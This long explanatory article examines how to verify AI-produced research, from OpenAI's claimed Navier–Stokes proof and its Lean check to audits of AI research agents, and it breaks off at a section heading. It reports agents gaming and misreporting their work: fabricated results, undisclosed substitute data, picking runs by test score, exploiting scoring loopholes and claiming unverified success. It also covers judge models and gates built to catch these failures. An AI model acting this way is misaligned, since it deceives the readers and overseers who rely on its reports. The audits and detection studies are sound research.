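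C allows an outside force and A does not, so they could both be true: the right force could make a fluid blow up even if a fluid left alone never does. OpenAI's theorem therefore answers the prize question but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside their team had yet reported confirming that their formal statement was the right one, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

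### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the work. The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI set groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.

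OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

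The general approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow under a smooth force, into a single flow that blows up. In their own results the combined force was no longer smooth, so they did not meet the Clay Institute's conditions. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up. Individual terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

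At first the public had only OpenAI's word for any of this. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had described its result on a press call, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had already published Lean versions of related results. Once OpenAI released its own paper and Lean files, anyone could check the theorem.

### What mathematicians and the Clay Institute say

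Mathematicians seem to agree that the theorem is correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the consensus rested on this. He also said that the paper was "not written for humans" and did not separate the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. OpenAI has since set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results.

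The Clay Mathematics Institute has been more reserved. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, described the problem as having "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled. The institute accepts that it wrote its prize rules when formal checking was much less developed, but it stands by the principles behind them, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

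Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) summarises those rules as requiring publication in a refereed journal or similar, then at least two years for mathematicians to examine the solution. The institute therefore could not award a prize for this proof before late 2028, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim one.

These positions are compatible. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the formal check before anyone understands the paper, provided the check covers everything it needs to.

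### How Lean checks a proof

A person or an AI system first writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean, then writes a proof, usually with the help of commands that search for the next steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Bugs in the search commands and bad guesses by an AI system do not matter, because the kernel tests the finished chain.

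The kernel is an independent check in the sense used earlier. A language model may write a false step because it resembles steps in its training data, but that resemblance does not make the kernel any more likely to accept it. Two language models grading a proof might well both accept the same false step.

The kernel itself could be faulty. Lean users mention a few small bugs, found within a year, that could have let it accept false proofs. The usual remedy is to export the proof and check it with separately written software. In *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), lists this option among its strengths. A false proof would then have to exploit faults in several programs at once.

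The reader also has to know which axioms the proof uses, meaning the statements it assumes without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, rests on three:

- `propext`: two statements that each imply the other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group related objects into classes, related objects end up in the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that has one.

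Mathematicians accept all three, but Lean also lets an author add more axioms. An author could declare the blowup of Navier–Stokes as an axiom and then derive it from that axiom in one line. The author could also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean would compile the file with a warning. NPR's description of compiling as the test of a complete proof is therefore slightly too simple.

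The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing everything the theorem assumes, including any `sorry`. For example, uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formal proof of older results about Navier–Stokes, reports only the three standard axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns about commands such as `native_decide`, which hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

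### A valid proof of the wrong statement

None of these checks can show that the formal statement means what its title suggests. Consider this short theorem:

```lean
theorem equation_holds :
    ∃ D : Set ℝ, ∀ x ∈ D, x ^ 2 = -1 :=
  ⟨∅, by simp⟩
```

In words, there is a set D of real numbers such that every x in D satisfies x² = −1. Someone trying to state that the equation has a real solution might write this by mistake. The equation has no real solution, because the square of a real number is never negative. The theorem is still true, and the last line proves it by choosing the empty set for D, which contains no number that could fail to satisfy the equation. If the statement also required D to contain at least one number, it would be false and nobody could prove it.

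The same mistake has happened with Navier–Stokes. In Freeman's forum thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), Lean users examined a public attempt to state the Millennium problem. Its definition of a solution set a default region where the equations had to hold, but anyone could choose another, including the empty one, where the equations hold automatically. The file also required a solution's lifetime to equal infinity, but stored it as an ordinary real number, which is always finite. Mirek Olšák, one of the users, exploited these errors to prove in a few lines each that smooth solutions never last forever and that they never break down. Those results contradict each other on the intended reading.

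Another user, Tomas Skrivan, wrote a replacement a few dozen lines long. He was still unsure whether the equation should hold from the first instant or only after it, and whether Lean's way of measuring derivatives exactly matched the official one. He offered the replacement to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean. One of its reviewers said in the same thread that they had approved wrong statements the week before.

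When a proof of a famous open problem compiles, that should raise some suspicion about the formal statement, because a faulty version may be far easier to prove than a faithful one. Training an AI system to produce proofs that compile also rewards it for finding the easier version. Skrivan worried that an AI system might hide such a trick in the middle of a long and impressive-looking argument. Running more checkers would not help, since they would all check the same faulty statement.

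Tools can reduce how much people have to read. Rute (2025) describes how Comparator and a similar program called SafeVerify use a "challenge file", which contains the theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. A user can then test whether a submitted proof proves that exact theorem. But somebody still has to check that the challenge file states the right problem.

OpenAI's repository for its Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, includes instructions for using Comparator. According to its description, the theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This wording matches statement C. To confirm that the Lean statement also matches, an expert could read it and the definitions it uses, and leave the proof to the kernel. The description does not include the vortex, and the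 Lean check does not cover the 166-page paper, which could contain an error even if the theorem is true.

Lean specialists confirmed the statement more publicly for the autumn's other major result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge developed with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and the formal proof is about 17 million lines long. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof a day after its release. They used tools to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, so they did not have to rely on Alpöge's or Claude's wording. NPR's account of the agreement about OpenAI's proof mentions only that the code compiled.

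A faulty statement still seems unlikely in OpenAI's case. Jason Rute argued in the January thread that Lean users would examine any claimed solution to a Millennium problem closely enough to tell whether it was real mathematics or "trivial broken Lean". Someone would probably have found a flaw like the empty region within weeks, because so many people had reason to look.

### What philosophers made of the four-colour theorem

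Mathematicians have argued about relying on computers since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove the four-colour theorem. It states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours showing that none of those arrangements could occur in such a map, and nobody could check that part by hand.

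Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians could previously survey a proof, going through it to see for themselves that it worked. One step of the four-colour proof instead rests on evidence that a computer ran properly and that its program was right. Tymoczko compared this to relying on an experiment, and concluded that people know the theorem partly on empirical grounds.

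Tymoczko also imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. After proving many theorems in the usual way, Simon starts to announce results whose proofs are too long for others to follow. His colleagues trust him so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

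Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980), in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, replied that this was nothing new. A mathematician who does a long calculation on paper also relies on empirical facts, such as having copied the figures correctly. That seems right, and it means that human and computer proofs differ only in degree.

Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) also rejected Tymoczko's conclusion. When you work through a long proof, you rely on your memory of the earlier lines, but that memory is not one of the proof's premises. Burge thinks your senses can play the same role when someone tells you something. You need them to receive the statement, but they need not be part of your justification for believing it. He extends this to computers, because an intelligible statement presented as true is a sign of a rational source, which may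 be the people who designed the machine. His principle of default acceptance therefore covers a computer's results, and the knowledge you gain from them need not be empirical.

Burge's default seems to apply as much to OpenAI's 166-page paper as to the kernel's result. But readers know that language models write convincing but false proofs, which is a reason to doubt the paper taken alone. They have no comparable reason to doubt the kernel when separate programs give the same result and the proof uses only the standard axioms. A Lean user can also read the kernel's code or write another checker, whereas Simon's colleagues could rely only on his record.

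Tymoczko's and Burge's positions lead to much the same practice for the reader. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another language for checked proofs. Whether or not the knowledge this gives is empirical, Gonthier's check left much less room for an error in the theorem. Most people who accept the theorem, or OpenAI's result, have never run the check and believe those who say they have. This is testimony too, but about something simple that any sceptic with a suitable computer can test.

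### Who found the proof, and with what help?

A successful check doesn't show how the proof was found. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI for that, and OpenAI had good reasons to present the result as its model's work.

OpenAI describes a fair amount of human steering. Its staff chose the problems and gave different versions of them to different groups of agents. After the Euler result, they moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful ideas and pass them between groups, including the one that found the proof. Buckmaster says that OpenAI staff first told him and Alpöge that there had been very little human input, and that he learned of the larger effort only during a later call. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes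 announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

The more serious dispute is about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. They had used several companies' AI tools, including OpenAI's, on the Euler equations with a smooth external force, and had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August. Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex throughout. Their approach also pointed towards statement C, which he says almost nobody else was pursuing. He told NPR that a lot of circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI knew much more about the pair's work than it admitted, though he added that the agents, rather than any person, might have known. He has also said he does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

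OpenAI denies using the pair's work. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It credits the pair with priority on the forced Euler problem and stresses that its own Euler proof establishes a different result. But it says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

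Both sides could therefore be honest. OpenAI's staff could know that they never opened the drafts without knowing whether traces of the drafts had influenced the model during training. Howlett notes that the company's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The similarity is limited evidence of copying, because both proofs draw on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also says that it assigned agents to all four of the Clay Institute's statements, which would explain why some worked on statement C without a tip.

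The timing is somewhat stronger evidence, but OpenAI already admits that the rumour prompted its effort. Even a vague rumour is useful to someone deciding where to spend several million dollars' worth of computing, because it suggests that a problem is within reach. The timing does not show that anyone passed on the method.

The two sides also disagree about what happened when they spoke. Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI says that it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and that it let them see its prompts.

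An outside investigator could settle part of this by searching the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged on Navier–Stokes for ideas found only in the private drafts. The training data would be harder to assess, because finding the drafts there would not prove that they had made a difference, although their absence would largely clear the company. The wider worry, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. It came up again later that month in a dispute over an enzyme system.

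### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives the number of significant results as 706. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

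A reader can treat the formalised results much like the Navier–Stokes theorem, except that fewer people will examine each statement. In the January thread, Rute said that he worried less about a Millennium problem than about "the little theorems" that would not get that attention. The kernel can check hundreds of proofs with no loss of accuracy, but somebody who knows the subject has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. With hundreds of statements to compare, a missing condition in one of them could go unnoticed for years.

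For the other manuscripts, readers have only an argument written by a language model and whatever checking specialists have time to do. The formalised results could be a biased sample of the model's work, which would make them a poor track record. Suppose OpenAI tried to formalise 500 manuscripts and succeeded with 400. The other 100 might include false theorems as well as true ones that were difficult to put into Lean. Readers would need to know how many attempts failed, and why, before using the successes to judge the unformalised manuscripts.

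A better test would be to have specialists thoroughly check a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts. If 95 out of 100 held up, a reader could reasonably give the next one roughly a 95% chance of being correct, at least if it came from a similar area of mathematics. That would be good enough for deciding what to read or try to prove next, but a poor basis for a long argument that depended on many such results. If errors were independent, an argument that needed 20 of these results would have only about a 36% chance of all 20 being correct.

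## The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory: what logs show that the paper does not

Unlike a formal proof, a paper about an experiment does not contain everything a checker needs, because the truth of its numbers depends on what happened before anyone wrote the paper. Researchers have studied this problem closely in two open-source research agents, The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. Both keep code and logs, so auditors could compare what each system did with what it wrote.

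### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist takes a description of a research task and carries out the project without human help. Its first version, from 2024, proposed ideas, wrote code by adapting fixed templates, ran the experiments, plotted the results, drafted a manuscript and simulated a peer review of it. Version 2 does not need templates. It starts with a file of proposed experiments, writes and runs several candidates, and then either develops the most promising one further or writes it up.

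Agent Laboratory starts from a researcher's own idea. It reviews the literature, makes a plan, prepares the data, runs experiments, interprets the results, and writes and revises a report. After each experiment, it scores the attempt between 0 and 1, and it builds on the highest-scoring attempt. People can give feedback at any stage, but the system can also run unaided.

Both systems choose which data to use and which attempt to build on before they write the paper, so these earlier choices can make the report selective.

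In 2025 a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted a paper by The AI Scientist, and in 2026 Chris Lu and colleagues described the system in *Nature*. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) point out in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that reviewers at journals and conferences mainly judge the manuscript and only occasionally the code. They can tell whether a paper is coherent and its question interesting, but they do not normally see the abandoned runs, the data the code actually loaded, or the step where the system chose what to report. The workshop's decision is therefore evidence about the manuscript, but only weak evidence about the work behind it.

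### How the audit tested for four failures

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and selecting the attempt with the best test score. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in any language model's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which counts as correct if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

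For the benchmark test, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. Each system received a "best known" accuracy for each dataset and had to pick four datasets. Agent Laboratory's picks did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist took 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers withheld the accuracies.

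The leakage test used deliberately wrong labels. If someone flips 20% of the labels in a test set at random, even a program that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%. A score well above that suggests the program has seen the test answers or the score comes from other data. The researchers ran each system 20 times with 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, without telling the system.

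Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist reported scores above the ceiling in five runs, including three of 100%. In those runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. The reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. A human scientist might do that early in a project, but would be expected to switch to the real data later or tell the reader.

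A reader of those papers would have been unlikely to notice the problem, because a score of 100% looks like success to anyone who doesn't know that the labels are wrong. But the systems did not inflate every result. Agent Laboratory reported accuracies below 60% in nine of its 20 runs, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

For the metrics test, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many different colours. They then mislabelled some test items so that one measure came out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist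 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics, but a reader who sees only the paper cannot tell whether the choice of metric was arbitrary.

The selection test used 20 projects from each system. Each project had five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. The test set is supposed to be kept for one final measurement, so the reversal should not have changed the choice. The AI Scientist never picked the attempt with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share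 rose from 1% to 10%.

Reporting only the attempt with the best test score exaggerates the result. Suppose five versions of a method are equally good and each test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

The reversed scores are somewhat unnatural, however. An attempt that does very well in training and badly on the test looks overfitted, meaning that it has memorised its training examples, and a careful scientist might also avoid it. The experiment shows that test scores influence both systems' choices, but it does not measure how inflated the results in their ordinary papers are.

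### Detecting the failures with and without logs

Luo and colleagues next measured how often a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the judge either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
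| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The judge did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Its warnings had a likelihood ratio of 47.0/44.3, or about 1.06, so they should hardly change a reader's mind. Adding the logs and code raised the ratio to 2.6. The largest improvement was for data leakage, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

A ratio of 2.6 is still modest. If one project in ten has a particular flaw, more than three quarters of this judge's warnings about it will be false alarms. The warnings would be useful for choosing which projects a person should check, but not for rejecting papers.

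The way the researchers built the examples may also have widened the gap. Natural cases of leakage and metric misuse were scarce, so they planted some. For leakage, they edited the code to put test data into the training set and changed the logs to match. They do not describe changing the papers, so a judge model that saw only the paper may have had nothing to find. A real reviewer has the same problem when a paper leaves out the relevant step, and a better judge model would not solve it.

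Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. They acknowledge that some failures may never appear in a log.

### Would human oversight catch them?

Developers of both systems reply that nobody should use them unsupervised. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said that such systems already come with plenty of disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said he and his colleagues do not advocate that people simply "publish the outputs as is". Both comments appear in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*.

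That fairly answers the charge that the developers oversold their systems, but whether it protects readers depends on what the overseers look at. Someone who reads only the finished manuscript is in the same position as the judge model that got 51.4% right. Shah said it took "a lot of sleuthing" to find the misbehaviour, even though his team had set the traps. NDTV says that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step.

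Papers that people helped to produce test this reply more directly. The 2025 conference Agents4Science invited papers with an AI system as the main author and allowed humans to contribute. Outside auditors later found that 38 of the 54 submissions they examined had at least one result that did not match its code or data.

### FabScore: checking a paper one number at a time

The tool those auditors used is FabScore, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML in *FabScore*. They applied it to 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. For each paper, a coding agent works through four steps:

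1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, and every figure label, as a separate claim.
2. It reads the paper, the code and any saved logs, and settles the claims that these plainly confirm or contradict.
3. For the remaining claims, it runs the relevant experiments.
4. It gives each claim a verdict: verified, unverifiable or fabricated. A fabrication can lie in the data, the experimental procedure or the reported result.

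One Agents4Science paper reported that a method called BiCA had a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5 points, where success meant reaching the goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script produced this rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of counting successes. FabScore classed this as a fabricated experiment.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Papers with at least one fabrication |
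|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems like The AI Scientist. Across all five groups, FabScore verified half of the 6,978 claims, could not settle 28.8%, and classified 21.2% as fabricated.

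A single fabricated claim is enough for a paper to count toward the 59.3% figure for accepted papers, and those papers contained about 90 claims each, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. It is more worrying that FabScore could verify only a fifth of their claims. Most of the rest were not shown to be wrong, but the agent could not confirm them from the files.

Chen and colleagues also use "fabrication" for any mismatch between paper and code, including honest mistakes. About four fifths of the fabricated claims involved an experiment that differed from its description. A judge model classified 45% of these cases as ones where simulated or hardcoded values had replaced part of the experiment, as in the BiCA example, and another 24% as wrongly programmed formulas. In the cases with wrong formulas, a run produced the number, but the number did not measure what the paper claimed.

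Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore flagged in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. They saw the tool's explanations while deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also didn't look for fabrications the tool had missed.

FabScore probably missed many fabrications. The main results come from running it on Anthropic's Claude Code. When the team ran it on OpenAI's Codex instead, it flagged 337 fabrications in the same 30 papers, and experts confirmed 270 of them. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, the Claude Code version found little more than half of the real fabrications. The true fabrication rate across all 144 papers is then probably higher than 21.2%.

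The rates also depend heavily on the system. Only three of the 30 papers by FARS, the newest system, contained fabrications, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be due to its more advanced models and more elaborate design. The AI Scientist's papers came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are a poor guide to current agents. According to *FARS* (2026), the system's developers had human experts review its papers and audited each paper against its source files, because existing automated reviewers are not designed to find invented results.

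Chen and colleagues' comparison with AI reviewers supports that decision. Agents4Science used AI reviewers, whose reports are public. They raised concerns about only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found in the Agents4Science papers. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself. They rarely compared the paper with the code.

### Code that runs but does not test the stated method

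An agent's code can run without errors and still carry out the wrong experiment, so running the code is not enough to check the agent's report. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this "methodological hallucination" in *Beyond Execution*. For example, an agent asked to test a method on images of 256 × 256 pixels might run out of memory, shrink the images to 64 × 64, and report the accuracy without mentioning the change. Agents have also substituted a lookup table containing the answers for a component that was supposed to learn.

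Some of these errors make a method look worse than it is. Some methods beat the alternatives only at large scale. If an agent runs one at a small scale without reporting the change, it may wrongly conclude that the method does not work.

Yu and colleagues built a tool, ABE-Ralph, for agents that reproduce published papers. Before the agent writes any code, the tool turns the original paper into a contract that fixes the data, the essential components and the comparisons. Afterwards it checks three things:

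- The new numbers must be close to the original ones, and the method must still beat whatever it beat before.
- The logs and the logic of the code must fit the hypothesis.
- The structure of the code must resemble that of the original method.

A reproduction fails if any check fails. Of 30 reproduction runs, 93% executed successfully, but the team still identified five kinds of scientific failure. The number and structure checks rely on an original paper, which an agent doing new research doesn't have, so somebody would have to write the contract for it.

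Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured how often a successful rerun is misleading. They began with 188 repositories of code and reports from an automated research system called AutoSOTA, but excluded 92, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. Of the remaining 96, only 33 reproduced their reported numbers, and in eight of those 33 the code did not match the stated method or experiment. Anyone who only reran the code would have accepted all eight. The team's auditing tool, ReAgent, caught seven by reading the code.

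In one repository, a report credited a particular way of adding features to the data with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The figures were real, but the code used a different technique, so a reader who relied on the report would have been misled about the cause of the improvement.

A result may be true even if a rerun fails to reproduce it. Another AutoSOTA report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could reproduce only 30.66. The full program could not run because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. ReAgent classed the result as blocked rather than contradicted.

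### Which check finds which flaw

The table uses flaws like those in the audits to show what each kind of check would normally reveal. The top row's example is from a FARS paper that reported an effect of about 10 percentage points when the effect in the saved results was 2.2.

| Flaw | Reading the paper | Comparing it with saved results | Reading the code | Rerunning the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
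| The paper gives 10 points, the results file 2.2 | No | Yes | No | Usually |
| The script adds noise to a fixed success rate | No | No | Yes | No |
| The system generated its own test data | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| The paper reports only the best of several attempts | No | Yes, if the log covers them all | Sometimes | Sometimes, with new random seeds |
| The code carries out a different method | No | No | Yes | No |

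Comparing a paper with its saved results takes little computing and would catch most of what FabScore calls result fabrication. In 86% of those cases, the reported value conflicted with the system's own records. The comparison would also help with misattributed numbers if it included checking which run each number came from.

Reading the paper alone can still help detect invented tables. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to look for mismatches between a table's text and its numbers. The method identified a high share of AI-fabricated tables with few false alarms. This does not contradict Luo and colleagues' coin-toss result, because their judge was looking for flaws in how a system had chosen data, metrics or runs, and the numbers in such cases can be genuine. *TAB-AUDIT* recommends using the method to choose papers for people to examine.

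Reading code can detect more of these flaws, but it can also produce many false alarms. Shen and colleagues adapted Luo's auditing method as a comparison for ReAgent. The adapted method found all 28 repositories whose code didn't match their reports, but Shen's accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 66 of the other 68. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 others.

The choice of model matters too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test in which eight models reviewed scientific code with planted defects. Individual models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 controls with no planted defect. Most of the objections to the controls were about real weaknesses, so counting all of these rejections as errors is slightly harsh.

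Agents sometimes disclose in their own reports that they exploited a flaw in how a task was scored. *Infinity Machine* (2026), about an agent that improves its own research methods, describes four such incidents. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before the human operator found it in the scores. One had listed the loophole under "review risk". Reading the reports takes little effort, but a report that mentions no exploit would be weak evidence of good conduct, because the other two incidents were discovered by other means.

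### Requiring evidence before an agent may claim success

A different approach is to block unsupported claims before they reach a paper. Ruiying Chen's *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a system with two gates. Before a task starts, three agents check that a contract names the run, files and measurements that would prove success. They reject placeholders such as "to be generated". After the task, ordinary software looks up the run in MLflow, a widely used program for recording experiments. The task passes only if the run exists, has finished and has left the required files.

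Chen first gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small tasks without the gates, prompting it to reflect on and criticise its own work. The model reported success on all eight, but the check could not verify any of them. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders.

The result shows that the model's claims of success did not depend on having evidence that anyone could look up. The model may still have completed some of the eight tasks, because recording runs in MLflow was optional without the gates, and a completed task could have left nothing for the check to find.

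The experiment is also very small. Each task took two to eight minutes and ran once in each condition. Ruiying Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or does not. But a language model may record its work in one run and fail to do so in the next, and only repeated runs would show how often it fails.

The case for two gates is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. When Chen used only the later gate, two of the eight tasks counted as "hallucinations". But by Chen's account the gate had caught and blocked both, so neither claim would have reached a reader. The earlier gate mainly saved the time of running badly specified tasks.

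A bad experiment can also easily pass EviBound's checks. The software checks measurements only if the contract requires it, and then only against a permitted range. Chen's example contract would accept any validation loss (a measure of a model's error on data held back from training) between 0 and 5. BiCA's script could have passed by saving its invented success rate in MLflow and marking the run as finished. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) objects more generally that EviBound verifies a task, and a completed task can still belong to a study that should not count.

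A stricter contract could also fix the dataset, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing between them before any code runs. An agent would then break the contract if it swapped in easier data or kept trying until something worked. Developers can prevent selection by test score more simply, by withholding the scores from the system until it has chosen which attempt to report.

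## Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher: two outside checks with different results

The AI Scientist chose which attempt to report partly based on the test scores. One way to prevent this is to have a person or program other than the agent decide whether its work succeeded. Two studies from the summer of 2026 did this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, a separate program scored the agents' work, and they made progress on all ten problems. In the other, human experts graded two papers by the agents and rejected both.

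### Ten problems with a fixed score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain small language models to reduce ten "alignment failures", which are ways a model acts against what its developers or users want. These included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and answering disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They trained a model with each method they tried for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

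A separate program then tested the retrained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it worked out how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 50% to 70% would get a share of 0.4, because it gained 20 of the 50 points available. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.25, and a single share of zero or less makes the overall score zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

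The agents knew each benchmark's name, what it measured and the original model's score on it. After each attempt they saw the overall score, the share for each benchmark and whether the model had passed a check for lost general ability. They never saw the test questions. For each problem, the team held back one more benchmark, in files only the scoring program could read.

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results. The harness froze this text so that the agent could not revise it after learning the score. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This arrangement is stricter than EviBound's because the agent never supplies the score. However, the reviewer and the agent are the same model, so they may well overlook the same problems.

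### How much of the improvement was real

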